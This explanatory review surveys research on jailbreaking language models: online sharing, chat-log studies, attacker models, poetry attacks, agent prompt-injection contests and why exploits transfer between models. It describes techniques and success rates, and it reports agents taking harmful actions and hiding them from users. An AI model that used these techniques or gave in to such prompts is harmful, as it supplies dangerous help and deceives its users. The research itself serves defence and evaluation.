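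| GPT-3.5 version | Plain question | Average jailbreak | Best jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| June | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% |
| November | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% |
| November, with typos in 5% of the jailbreak's words | – | 38.8% | 77.8% |

The success rate for plain questions did not change, so OpenAI had not made the model stricter about the topics themselves. When the researchers attached one of the old jailbreaks to a harmless question, such as "What is 1 + 1?", the November version refused to answer. They suspect that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard against jailbreak prompts. The change depended heavily on exact wording, since a few typos restored much of the lost success.

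Timm and colleagues argue that companies tend to patch a prompt's exact text while the idea behind it still works. Much of a jailbreak's text can be replaced. Yu and colleagues altered one of the most effective prompts they had collected and found that renaming the model's character made little difference. Removing the statements that the character had no morals, or that it must never refuse, cut the success rate by almost half. A user who keeps the essential parts and rewrites the rest has a prompt that the developer may not have seen.

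Inie and colleagues likewise found that specific techniques become outdated sooner than general strategies. Even experienced users can confuse the two. One interviewee wondered whether prompt injection had lasted only from early to late 2022, because the classic wording no longer seemed to work on Anthropic's model. The underlying weakness that David C described still existed in 2025.

### Where people share jailbreaks now

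Reddit's main forum for jailbreaking ChatGPT had about 13,500 accounts when Shen and colleagues collected their data. It had more than 229,000 when Reddit banned it in December 2025, according to PiunikaWeb (2025), a technology news site. X was tightening its rules on jailbreaking at about the same time.

Jailbreaks also circulate among people with clearly harmful aims. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) examines how people create and share sexual images of others without their consent. On 4chan, an anonymous message board, they discussed jailbroken general-purpose models as well as models anyone could download. Two groups the study calls "Genners" and "Educators" were especially prominent there. Most of the sharing on Reddit promoted commercial tools.

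Ryan Aliapoulios of Open Measures, which tracks online threats, sees a similar division of labour in jailbreaking more generally. He says in IT Brew's *Research on AI jailbreakers reveals where they go to sell their wares* that a niche interest has become an ecosystem in which each platform has its own role. This is one analyst's description and does not measure how many people succeed. If he is right, someone with a harmful aim may no longer need to discover an exploit, because other people will supply or explain one.

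### What chat logs show

Most people who use chatbots never post a jailbreak, so *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) searched two large public collections of chatbot conversations to find out what they try. From the conversations that OpenAI's moderation software had flagged, the researchers kept the roughly 16,850 messages that drew a harmful answer from a model with light safety training. They read about 200 of these to compile a starting list of 35 tactics, then had GPT-4 look for those tactics and any new ones in the rest.

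GPT-4 found 105,438 uses of tactics, about six per prompt, which the researchers grouped into 5,688 kinds, such as adding a content warning or disguising the harm as humour. The same method found 510 kinds in a collection of 666 DAN-style prompts. The larger count doesn't prove that ordinary users are more inventive, since it came from 25 times as many prompts. It also depends on how similar two tactics must be to count as one, and GPT-4 may have mistaken ordinary features of someone's writing for deliberate tactics.

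By comparison, harmful prompts in three public safety training datasets averaged fewer than 2.1 tactics each. If companies' private data were similar, their models would have had little practice refusing the kinds of prompts users write. This would be another case of mismatched generalisation, the failure Wei and colleagues described.

Jailbreak attempts may also be no more elaborate than ordinary conversation. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) compared the two on measures such as length, vocabulary, readability and predictability. It analysed a sample of about 104,000 conversations from a collection of 2.2 million, which included sessions from two red-teaming events at DEF CON, a hacker conference.

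They expressed each difference as Cliff's delta:

δ = P(jailbreak scores higher) − P(normal scores higher)

Here P is the probability when one message is drawn at random from each group. A δ of 0 means neither group tends to score higher, and a δ of 1 means the jailbreak always does. The average δ over 36 comparisons was 0.016. The largest difference was in length, where δ was 0.20 between successful jailbreaks and normal conversations. If there are no ties, this means the jailbreak message is longer 60% of the time.

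Creo and colleagues conclude that there is a practical limit to how complex people's jailbreaks become. However, they counted a conversation as a jailbreak attempt if the user's messages scored above a threshold for toxic language, and as a successful one if the chatbot's replies did too. This method could count an angry user who swears at a chatbot as attempting a jailbreak, and miss someone who politely asks for bomb-making instructions.

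Other evidence suggests that this definition misses many jailbreaks. When Shen and colleagues measured toxicity with a different tool, only 0.01% of the answers to the original DAN family of prompts were toxic, even though prompts of this kind often worked. The log analysis is good evidence that people do not need complicated language to get offensive replies, but it is much weaker evidence about how people get dangerous instructions.

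No simple definition would solve the problem. *JailbreakHunter* (2024), which presents a tool for finding jailbreaks in chat logs, describes the boundary between jailbreaks and normal conversation as unclear. Shen and colleagues likewise found that most of their jailbreaks were close in meaning to ordinary prompts for games and role play. However, the jailbreaks that people trade online were longer, averaging 555 tokens, about one and a half times the length of regular shared prompts. They also tended to get longer when OpenAI updated ChatGPT.

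### AI models as attackers

People can now leave much of the prompt writing to a language model. Yu and colleagues took 766 failed prompts from their user study and had a model revise each one repeatedly, until 729 of them got GPT-3.5 to write a fake news story. This took up to 100 rounds per prompt, which a program can run easily but most people wouldn't have the patience for. In *WildTeaming at Scale*, a model that built prompts from users' tactics succeeded on 79.9% of 159 harmful requests to GPT-4, after an average of 8.6 tries.

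Reasoning models can also carry out an entire jailbreak conversation. Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026), in *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, instructed four of them to jailbreak nine widely used models, one of which was also an attacker. Each conversation lasted ten turns, with no human help after it began. The 70 harmful requests covered topics such as weapons, poisons and cybercrime. Three models, two of which were also targets, rated the answers from 0 to 5. Only a 5 counted as a success, and the researchers reserved it for detailed guidance that a layperson could follow.

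The reported overall success rate of 97.14% means that 68 of the 70 requests succeeded at least once. But each request had 36 chances, one for every pairing of attacker and target. If every pairing had succeeded only 10% of the time, independently of the others, about 98% of requests would have succeeded at least once. The results for individual targets are more useful, although they also count a request as a success if any of the four attackers succeeded.

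| Target model | Requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.4% |
| Qwen3 30B | 71.4% |
| GPT-4o | 61.4% |
| o4-mini | 34.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 32.9% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 2.9% |

When the researchers sent the requests directly, the highest success rate for any target was 4.3%, so the conversations made a difference. The choice of attacker also mattered. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on 90% of requests against at least one target, but Qwen3 235B succeeded on only 13%. Qwen3 often revealed its tactics to the target and sometimes tried to prevent the jailbreak it was supposed to carry out.

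The attacking models used flattery or friendly talk in about 85% of their messages and presented the request as education or research in 69%. Hagendorff and colleagues had suggested most of these strategies in the instructions, so the models contributed fluency and persistence more than new ideas. Using a model still lowers the skill an attack requires, because one person can write the instructions and thousands can copy them. Developers can also defend against such attacks by training models to refuse the attacker's role. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes withdrew on ethical grounds, though typically only after its attack had succeeded.

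A beginner who wants to use an existing jailbreak has to choose one. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (Shukla, Ritik and colleagues, 2026) notes that many supposedly new jailbreaks are rediscoveries of known techniques. The researchers collected 70 known attacks and tested whether a bandit algorithm could choose among them. Bandit algorithms are named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler facing several machines with unknown odds has to split plays between learning which machine pays best and playing that one. Suppose one attack works 20% of the time and another 60%. Choosing between them at random succeeds 40% of the time, while an algorithm that learns from each result gets closer to 60%.

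The researchers tested this approach on 15 open-weight models with 1,239 harmful requests. The best single attack succeeded about 73% of the time on average. When the algorithm could try five attacks on each request, at least one succeeded up to 97% of the time. The algorithm helped most on models with unusual weaknesses. On a 20-billion-parameter model from OpenAI, the attack that worked best on most other models succeeded only 6% of the time, while the algorithm succeeded 49% of the time when choosing one attack per request.

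These figures make the attacks look more powerful than they are, because the models answered 44% of the requests with no jailbreak. Even when the algorithm could choose only from the ten weakest attacks, it succeeded about 50% of the time. Without any attack, the models answered 50% of requests phrased in technical jargon and 39% of simpler ones. Shukla and colleagues used language models to write many of the technical versions, so a beginner could do the same.

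Anyone who runs an open-weight model can also weaken its refusals by retraining it, so results on hosted chatbots are more relevant to a beginner. Shukla and colleagues ran only a small test on a hosted chatbot. They trained the algorithm on a Llama model and then used its choices on Grok, where 21% of attempts succeeded, although the rate varied considerably with the settings and the time of day. Training directly on a hosted chatbot would be risky for an attacker, because the main experiments used about 9,000 practice requests and a company could notice that many harmful requests from one account.

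### How easy is it?

People who follow jailbreaks online mostly see the successes. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) describes JailbreakChat, a website that ran from early 2023 to 2024. Its users voted on whether each prompt worked, and the site listed the most popular prompts first. A visitor would have seen apparently reliable jailbreaks, but not how many attempts had failed before anyone posted them.

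Even prompts that people thought worth sharing were often unreliable. Yu and colleagues collected 448 of them, leaving out those with negative votes, and tested them on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and PaLM 2, a Google model. The models gave something other than a refusal 20% to 29% of the time, depending on the type of prompt. Only four prompts worked consistently across harmful topics and on all three models. Shen and colleagues found much higher success rates for shared prompts, but they used different questions and a different standard of success.

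A prompt can also avoid a refusal without getting a useful answer. Yu and colleagues generated five answers to each combination of prompt and request and scored the best one on the same scale from 0 to 3. For every type of prompt, the average of these best scores was below 1, the score for an answer with no useful information, although some individual answers were detailed.

Shen and colleagues tested questions on 13 topics from OpenAI's usage policy. For some topics, GPT-3.5 answered most of the questions even without an exploit. The table shows results for the March 2023 version of the model.

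| Topic | Plain question | Average jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Political lobbying | 96.7% | 89.6% |
| Financial advice | 80.0% | 74.6% |
| Legal opinions | 78.0% | 77.9% |
| Malware | 8.7% | 64.0% |
| Illegal activity | 5.3% | 51.7% |
| Fraud | 0.7% | 63.2% |

On the first three topics, jailbreaks made no difference or slightly reduced success. Some gave the model such a narrow role that it refused requests it would otherwise have answered. A report that a jailbreak gets political advice 90% of the time would be accurate but misleading.

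The figures for fraud and malware are more convincing. GPT-3.5 refused nearly all the plain questions about fraud, but answered most of them when the researchers added a prompt that people had shared online. So in 2023, a beginner could get past real refusals by copying and pasting. This is now much harder on the best-protected systems, where even expert testers need far more time, but the results for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o show that some widely used models were still easy to exploit in 2025.

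## How far exploits carry over between models

Anyone who copies a jailbreak from a forum relies on transfer, because the prompt may have been written for another model or an older version of the same one. To measure transfer, researchers have to test exactly the same prompt on different models. An attacker who rewrites a prompt after every refusal may jailbreak ten models without showing that any one prompt works on two of them.

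Only a few tests of current models use exactly the same prompt wording on every model. They show that a single prompt can work on models from many companies, but that the best-protected models resist most prompts that work on others.

### One prompt on 23 models

In September 2025, a safety researcher found a jailbreak by accident while generating test data for software that monitors AI agents. After two or three hours of changes, the prompt worked reliably on one model. Within about three days, the researcher confirmed that it worked on three of the four leading models of the time, without adjusting it for any of them.

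The researcher later tested a refined version on 23 models from seven providers, using 179 requests for help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. Each model received every request twice, once plainly and once inside the prompt. Claude Sonnet 4 scored the answers with StrongREJECT's instructions, and only a perfect score counted as a success.

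The prompt succeeded on nearly every request to DeepSeek's models, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but never on three newer Anthropic models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 5. Of 21 models, 17 gave at least one answer with a perfect score when reasoning was turned off or set to the minimum, and 15 did when it was set to high.

Anthropic has improved both its safety training and its external classifiers since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 100%. The researcher could partly separate the effects of the two by counting empty replies, which usually mean that a safeguard outside the model blocked the exchange. About half of the requests to Opus and Sonnet got empty replies, but none of those to Haiku did, so Haiku's score of zero probably reflects its training. However, a company could also replace a blocked answer with a short apology instead of leaving it empty.

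Models usually resisted the prompt better when they reasoned before answering. On Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, the prompt's success rate fell from 99.4% without reasoning to 23.5% with it. On its successor, Kimi K3, the rate fell from about 20% to zero, and K3 identified the prompt as a jailbreak attempt in its written reasoning in at least 86% of cases. Reasoning had the opposite effect on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which accepted the prompt at once and used the extra reasoning to make its harmful answers more detailed.

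A recognisable jailbreak can make a model more cautious. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 15 of the 179 requests when they were asked plainly, mostly remarking that the information was already public, but answered none when they were placed inside the jailbreak prompt. In 2023, Shen and colleagues saw an updated GPT-3.5 refuse harmless questions because they came with an old jailbreak.

The researcher also removed the prompt's six components one at a time and tested the results on a subset of the models, run without reasoning. Removing the most important component lowered success by 98 percentage points on Claude 3.7 Sonnet but by 49 on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which still answered 47% of the requests. Removing another made no difference on any model. Each of the other five mattered a great deal on at least one model, but not always the same one. A prompt with several components can therefore transfer even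 if the models don't all share one weakness, because different components work on different models.

Other people cannot repeat this test because the prompt is private, and each set of 179 requests ran only once. The researcher also began reporting the prompt to companies in September 2025, so some newer models may resist it because their developers fixed this particular problem. Grok 4 was among the easiest models to break that autumn, but in later tests the Grok models resisted the prompt much better, and Grok 4.5 gave only one partly harmful answer. Yet Grok 4.5 was the weakest of the four leading models in FAR.AI's test. A model's resistance to one known prompt is therefore weak evidence that it will resist others.

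### Harmful requests in verse

In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) tested a simpler change. They wrote 20 poems in English and Italian, each describing a harmful task through metaphor and ending with an explicit instruction. They sent every poem once to each of 25 models from nine providers, without adapting it to any of them.

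Across 25 models, an average of 62% of the poems got a harmful answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave harmful answers to all 20 poems and GPT-5 nano to none. Each poem's text was the same for every model, so the number of models it worked on directly measures how far it carried over. The two most successful poems, both about cyberattacks, worked on 21 models, while the least successful, about psychological abuse, worked on six.

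Bisconti and colleagues report no results for the same 20 requests in prose, so it's unclear how much of the 62% success rate was due to the verse. Their larger experiment tested both forms. They took 1,200 harmful requests from AILuminate, a public safety benchmark, and had DeepSeek-R1 rewrite each one as a poem, using five of the handwritten poems as examples of style. Across all 25 models, the success rate rose from 8% in prose to 43% in verse.

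| Provider | Prose | Verse |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 9.9% | 72.0% |
| Mistral AI | 21.9% | 70.7% |
| Google | 8.9% | 65.8% |
| Qwen | 6.3% | 62.2% |
| Moonshot AI | 6.1% | 52.2% |
| Meta | 8.3% | 46.5% |
| xAI | 11.9% | 35.0% |
| OpenAI | 1.8% | 8.7% |
| Anthropic | 2.1% | 5.2% |

Most providers' models refused the plain requests at similar rates, so testing only with plain requests would have missed most of the differences between them. For example, Qwen's models answered fewer of the plain requests than Google's or Meta's did, but they answered 62% of the poems.

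Harmful requests written in verse worked well against most providers' models but barely at all against some others, so the paper overstates how general the effect is when it describes the weakness as present in every model tested. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave harmful answers to 2.3% of the requests in prose and only 0.6% in verse. For several models from OpenAI and Anthropic, verse raised the rate by less than four percentage points.

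Bisconti and colleagues also suggest that poems work less well on smaller models, perhaps because these models fail to decode the metaphors. The GPT-5 family fits this idea, as poems succeeded 6.1% of the time on the full model, 3.7% on mini and 1.5% on nano. But OpenAI's two open-weight models show the reverse, with success rates of 23.3% for the smaller one and 8.9% for the larger. The provider predicted the success rate better than model size did.

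The scoring may contain errors. Three open-weight models judged the answers by majority vote. All three were also among the models tested, and one of them, DeepSeek-R1, had written the converted poems. People labelled 600 of the answers and mostly agreed with the judges, which makes a large error unlikely. However, the judges counted any compliant engagement with a harmful request as unsafe, so even a vague answer in the spirit of the poem could count. StrongREJECT would probably have given lower figures.

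Later work extends the method to other literary forms. *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (2026) tested 40 short stories that add a fictional setting and a structured task to the change of style. It suggests that poems mainly exploit mismatched generalisation, while the stories also create competing objectives, though both mechanisms probably play a part in each form. *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (2026) argues that models may only have learned to refuse requests written in a familiar way, and that their high refusal rates on explicit requests have led people to think single messages are no longer a serious threat.

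### Attacks on AI agents

The largest tests of transfer come from public competitions to break AI agents (models that can use tools, for example to read email or buy things). In March and April 2025, Gray Swan and AISI ran a contest with 22 models and 44 scenarios. In one scenario, participants had to persuade an agent acting as a medical clerk to reveal another patient's records. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people competing for $171,800 in prizes made 1.8 million attempts, of which about 62,000 succeeded.

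Many of these attacks were prompt injections hidden in documents or tool results, which succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for direct messages. The results therefore cover prompt exploits in general and may not fully apply to jailbreaks.

The organisers selected 4,700 successful attacks and ran them on 19 models, including two that had not been in the contest. They arranged the results in a transfer matrix, a table with a row for each model on which an attack was found and a column for each model on which they tried it. Each cell gives:

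transfer rate from A to B = (attacks found on A that succeed on B) / (attacks found on A and tried on B)

Attacks found on the more resistant models tended to work on the less resistant ones too. Models from the same company, such as Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, had similar weaknesses. Some models were vulnerable to attacks found on almost any other model. One template, with only the harmful task swapped, got Gemini 1.5 Flash to break the rules in 58% of scenarios, and Llama 3.3 70B and Cohere's Command-R in 33% each.

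More capable models were not reliably harder to break. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini scored similarly on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, but differed greatly in their resistance to attack. GPT-4.5 was far larger and more capable than GPT-4o but not correspondingly more robust.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives more precise figures from a second contest, in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 newer models. All the attacks were prompt injections, and in most scenarios an attack succeeded only if the agent both took a harmful action and hid it from the user. Success rates ranged from 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers then ran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all 13 models and two others.

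| Model on which the attack was found | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | – | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | over 10% | up to 69% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 | 1–5% | over 10% on each |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

Dziemian and colleagues infer that attacks which overcome strong safety training exploit more fundamental weaknesses in how models follow instructions. They may be right, but the same pattern could arise without any such weakness. Suppose three models can resist attacks up to strengths of 2, 5 and 8, and people have three attacks, of strengths 3, 6 and 9. All three attacks break the least resistant model, but only the strongest breaks the most resistant one, and it breaks the other two models as well. Attacks found on the most resistant model then transfer perfectly,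 and those found on the least resistant transfer poorly, because only strong attacks succeed on the most resistant model.

However, some attacks evidently work better on some models than on others, so ranking models by overall robustness cannot explain all the results. Gemini 2.5 Pro was by far the easiest model to break during the contest, but when the researchers reran the selected attacks, 45% worked on it, compared with 53% on Qwen3 VL and 51% on Amazon's Nova 1 Premier. The most effective techniques also differed between model families.

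The figures for Opus also need some caution because they are based on only 44 attacks, and a few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the whole contest. Participants could also adapt an attack that had worked on one model for use on another, which may make transfer look more common than it would be among independently written attacks.

An attack that succeeds once can fail when rerun on the same model. For the Claude and GPT models, rerun attacks succeeded at least 50% of the time. The transfer rates of 44% to 81% therefore understate how well attacks carry over, because many of the failures on other models probably reflect the attacks' ordinary unreliability.

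The link between capability and robustness was again weak. The correlation between a model's GPQA score and the success rate of attacks on it was −0.31, so capability would explain only about a tenth of the variation (0.31² ≈ 0.10). With so few models, the correlation was not statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on GPQA, but attacks on them succeeded 8.5% and 4.8% of the time, respectively. Within the Claude family, the more capable models did resist attacks better. As in the poetry study, a company's training methods seem to matter more than its model's capability.

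### Claims about every model

News reports often describe a new exploit as working on all chatbots. In July 2026, *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) summarised a Wall Street Journal story about Cisco's test of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The researchers got information about biological weapons from all three within five turns by gradually steering the conversation. According to the headline, attack success rates "hit 88%".

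That number matches the highest success rate for attacks over several messages (88.30%) in the report Cisco had published in May. But Cisco measured that rate on Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning turned off, across many topics. If the headline took its number from there, the number doesn't measure how often ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini help with biological weapons.

A test in which the attacker steers each conversation also doesn't measure whether a prompt transfers between models. It shows at most that one general approach can work on several models. The May report includes a better test, which sent the same 2,006 single messages to 15 models. The success rate ranged from 2.19% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 64.91% on Amazon's Nova Micro, so most of the messages that worked on Nova Micro failed on Claude Opus 4.5.

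Cisco sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in showing that the models alone are unsafe, but it is fairly open about the limits of its May report. Its researchers chose some of the prompts because they were known to succeed often, relied on existing labels of success without rechecking them, and tested models without the filters that a finished product may have. The figures are therefore a poor estimate of everyday risk. They are more useful for comparing models, since each model received the same single messages. Cisco ranked Claude as much more resistant than Grok to these messages, which agrees with the poetry results.

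The same month, a well-known jailbreaker who uses the name Pliny the Liberator announced an exploit for all models but withheld the prompt. Without it, outsiders cannot tell whether the same text works on every model, how often it fails, or whether Pliny adjusts it for each one. Pliny has found real exploits before, including one for GPT-5.2 that resembles the accidental discovery of September 2025. But FAR.AI's 1,500 combinations included no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so an exploit that reliably broke both would be an exception, and the claim needs better evidence than an announcement.

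### Whether jailbroken answers are any good

An exploit that gets past refusals on many models is still of little use if the answers are wrong. None of these transfer tests checked whether harmful instructions would work in practice. Even StrongREJECT can give a high score to a confident but wrong answer. The agent contests avoid much of this problem, since a program can usually check whether the agent took the forbidden action.

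*The Jailbreak Tax* tested Llama models that had been told to refuse maths. It also tested Claude 3.5 Haiku on school maths problems that the researchers had reworded, for instance to be about bombs, so that the model would refuse them without extra training. For comparison, they wrote a version about unicorns and other odd but harmless subjects, and kept only the problems that the model solved in that form.

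Researchers tested eight types of jailbreak. On school maths problems, the worst cut a Llama model's accuracy by up to 92%, while many-shot jailbreaking and overriding the instruction to refuse reduced it little or not at all. On one problem whose answer was 20, the jailbroken model made a mistake halfway through its working and got 7. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, the two attacks in which another model rewrites the prompt got an answer more than 99% of the time but reduced accuracy by up to 26%.

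A jailbreak's success rate was a poor predictor of how much it reduced a model's accuracy. Accuracy did not fall consistently more on harder problems than on easy ones, and the largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters, lost about as much as the smaller ones. These results suggested that many exploits were much less useful to attackers than their success rates implied, and that better models would not necessarily change this.

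A year later, in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Anthropic researchers applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models while asking them harmless biology and science questions. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced red-teamers, and 19 used ciphers. On average, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its normal accuracy, but Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7% when set to reason as much as possible.

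The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest, because they tested different kinds of attack. The largest losses in *The Jailbreak Tax* came from attacks that rewrite the context of a question. This rewriting may distract the model or obscure what it has to calculate. The Anthropic study used fixed templates and ciphers, and the templates without ciphers caused single-digit losses in every model from Claude Sonnet 4 upwards. In both studies, some attacks that left the question largely intact did little damage to the answer.

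For ciphers, much of the loss comes from models failing to decode the text. In a sample of answers from three Claude models, decoding success correlated with accuracy at 0.79, and Opus 4.5 could read several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. An encoded request that works on a strong model may therefore fail on a weaker one that cannot read it, which reverses the usual direction of transfer. Wei and colleagues, for example, found that Base64 worked far better on GPT-4 than on GPT-3.5.

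Jailbreaks reduce a model's performance more when the task needs several steps of reasoning. Across the five Claude models, accuracy fell by 21.8% on the benchmark that needed the most reasoning and by 12.0% on the one that needed the least. Longer jailbreaks also tended to reduce performance more. In a preliminary test on a longer task with tools, some of the jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 without safety training by 40% on average.

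The Anthropic researchers scored each jailbreak by its best result across ten phrasings of the question, to imitate an attacker who tries several. They studied only their own company's models, and most of the 28 jailbreaks do not get past its current classifiers. The performance loss on harmless questions may also differ from the loss on harmful ones. Even so, a developer can no longer assume that a jailbroken model will be too impaired to give useful answers. If an exploit transfers from a weaker model to a stronger one, the stronger model will probably give the better answer.

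### What carries over: the text, the idea or neither

The same text can work on several models. The most successful poems worked unchanged on 21 of 25 models, and the accidental jailbreak worked on three of the first four models its author tried. In the second agent contest, Dziemian and colleagues found a group of 63 nearly identical attacks, all written by one participant, that worked on nine models and in 21 of the 41 scenarios.

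This kind of transfer can end once a developer sees the exploit's text, and it is far from guaranteed. The organisers of the same contest published 95 attacks that worked on Qwen but on none of the closed models they tried.

The idea behind an exploit lasts longer than its exact wording. Every component of the accidental jailbreak had already appeared in published research, but the combination still worked on many models. Its author and Pliny also wrote similar prompts independently.

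But the idea behind an exploit does not guarantee success either, especially against better-protected models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 45% of the handwritten poems but only 9.7% of the requests that DeepSeek-R1 had turned into verse. For DeepSeek's V3.1 model, the figures were 95% and 76.7%. The two sets of poems contained different requests, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that almost any verse works on a weak model, while a stronger one is vulnerable mainly to careful writing. In Cisco's tests, success also varied more with the model than with the strategy. The average success rates of its five strategies for longer conversations differed by only about ten percentage points, but for each strategy the gap between the most and least vulnerable models was at least 79 points.

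Similar training and similar internal representations may explain why exploits carry over between models. Knowing which model an exploit was found on helps predict where else it will work. An attack that breaks one of the most resistant models will probably break many others, unless it depends on an ability that weaker models lack. An attack found on an easy target will often fail on the best-protected models.

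## Why plain-language exploits carry over

Companies build their chatbots separately, yet the same plain-English prompt can get past the safety training of several. One possible reason is that language models learn to organise text in similar ways, so a prompt that one model handles badly is often handled badly by others. Angell and colleagues tested this idea on 20 open-weight models. They measured how similarly the models represented text and checked whether similar models had the same weaknesses. Then they made some models more alike to see whether more exploits carried over.

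### Measuring how similar two models are

The models belonged to three families, Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen 2.5, and had between 0.5 and 70 billion parameters. The researchers applied 33 types of jailbreak to StrongREJECT's 313 requests, which made 10,329 prompts, and sampled ten answers to each prompt from every model. A prompt's strength on a model is again the mean of the ten StrongREJECT scores, and its success is the highest score. For nearly one prompt in five, the scores covered the full range from 0 to 1.

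Comparing representations is harder because each model has its own system. Llama 3.2 1B uses 2,048 numbers per token and Llama 3.3 70B uses 8,192. Even if two models use lists of the same length, the fifth number in one need not correspond to the fifth number in the other. Angell and colleagues therefore compared which prompts each model represents as close to one another. They ran 10,000 harmless instructions through a model and recorded the representation of the last token about four-fifths of the way through the layers. For each prompt, they found the 100 others with the closest representations. This gives a nearest-neighbour graph, in which an arrow runs from each prompt to each of its neighbours. The similarity of two models is:

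similarity = (arrows in both graphs) / (arrows in at least one graph)

As an invented example, suppose there are only five prompts, and each has one arrow, to its single nearest neighbour.

| Prompt | Nearest neighbour in model X | Nearest neighbour in model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Poem about bread | poem about the sea | bread recipe |
| Poem about the sea | poem about bread | question about tides |
| Bread recipe | soup recipe | poem about bread |
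| Soup recipe | bread recipe | bread recipe |
| Question about tides | poem about the sea | poem about the sea |

Model X mostly groups prompts by the kind of text they ask for, and model Y mostly by subject. Each graph has five arrows, and two arrows appear in both, so there are eight different arrows in all. The similarity is 2/8, or 0.25.

The measure comes from Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola, who proposed the platonic representation hypothesis in 2024. The hypothesis is that models trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. If that is right, and if similar representations make exploits transfer, exploits could carry over more often as models improve. But the 20 models were still far from identical, with similarity rarely above 0.5, the level at which two models share about two-thirds of each prompt's neighbours.

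### Which models share weaknesses

Angell and colleagues measured transfer from model A to model B by how well a prompt's strength on A predicts whether it works on B. Their score is the chance that a randomly chosen prompt that works on B was stronger on A than a randomly chosen prompt that fails on B. Suppose two prompts work on B, with strengths of 0.8 and 0.3 on A, and two fail on B, with strengths of 0.5 and 0.1. The working prompt is stronger in three of the four possible comparisons, so the score is 0.75. A score of 0.5 would mean that strength on A does not help predict success on B. The researchers averaged the scores for the two directions, A to B and B to A.

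No pair of very similar models had a low score, but dissimilar pairs varied widely, and some scored high. In a talk about the work, Angell (2026) called the overall correlation loose. The correlation was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters, but only six models are that large. They form only 15 pairs, and three of the six are closely related Llama models.

High similarity therefore seems to be sufficient for shared weaknesses but not necessary. The correlation does not establish that similar representations are the cause, because pairs from the same family were also the most similar. Models in a family often share much of their pretraining data, and developers sometimes train one on another's answers. The score also measures only whether the same prompts work best on both models, so one may still refuse far more often than the other.

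A listener at the talk objected that Llama would have almost the same representations of harmless prompts before and after refusal training, but would behave completely differently when asked for something harmful. Angell accepted that someone could construct such a counterexample. The study did not contain one, because all 20 models had been through safety training. Angell defended using harmless prompts on the grounds that they make the test harder to pass. They reveal nothing directly about refusals, so any link between similar representations and shared weaknesses is more surprising.

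### Making two models more alike

The researchers then changed how similar some models were through distillation, training one model (the student) on the answers of another (the teacher). They did this with three pairs from different families.

| Teacher | Student |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
| Gemma 2 27B | Qwen 2.5 14B |

The researchers trained each student on its teacher's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. Training on harmless answers alone would have destroyed the student's refusals, so they mixed in 5,120 refusals of harmful requests that the student itself had generated before the training. The training data included none of the teacher's responses to harmful requests or jailbreaks.

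The experiment separates shared representations from shared safety training by having one model copy a teacher's answers about topics like cooking or grammar. If exploits carry over only because the two models learned to refuse from similar examples, this copying should make no difference. If they carry over because the models represent text similarly, it should make exploits carry over more often.

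Similarity rose early in training and then levelled off. Between Gemma and Qwen it rose from 0.28 to 0.42, or from about 44 shared neighbours in every 100 to about 59. In the other two pairs it rose by 0.10 to 0.12. Distillation within a family had almost no effect on similarity.

Transfer rose too. Angell and colleagues took the prompts that were strong against the student, using cut-offs from 0.5 to 0.9, and averaged their success scores on the teacher. The average rose in all three pairs at every cut-off, and it rose most in the pair with the largest models. The conference version of the paper, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, presents this as evidence that goes beyond correlation.

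The teacher did not change during the experiment, so no prompt became more effective against it. The average score on the teacher could rise only because a different set of prompts was now strong against the student. Suppose three prompts are strong against the student and score 0.9, 0.6 and 0 on the teacher, for an average of 0.5. If the student learns to resist the third prompt, the average covers only the first two and rises to 0.75.

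We would expect this if the student's weaknesses were moving towards the teacher's. But we would also expect it if the student had simply become harder to break, because the few exploits that still worked would be stronger, and strong exploits tend to work on many models. Training each student on a second, unrelated teacher would help separate the two explanations. When a listener asked whether the choice of teacher mattered or whether any extra training would have the same effect, Angell said there was not enough evidence to tell.

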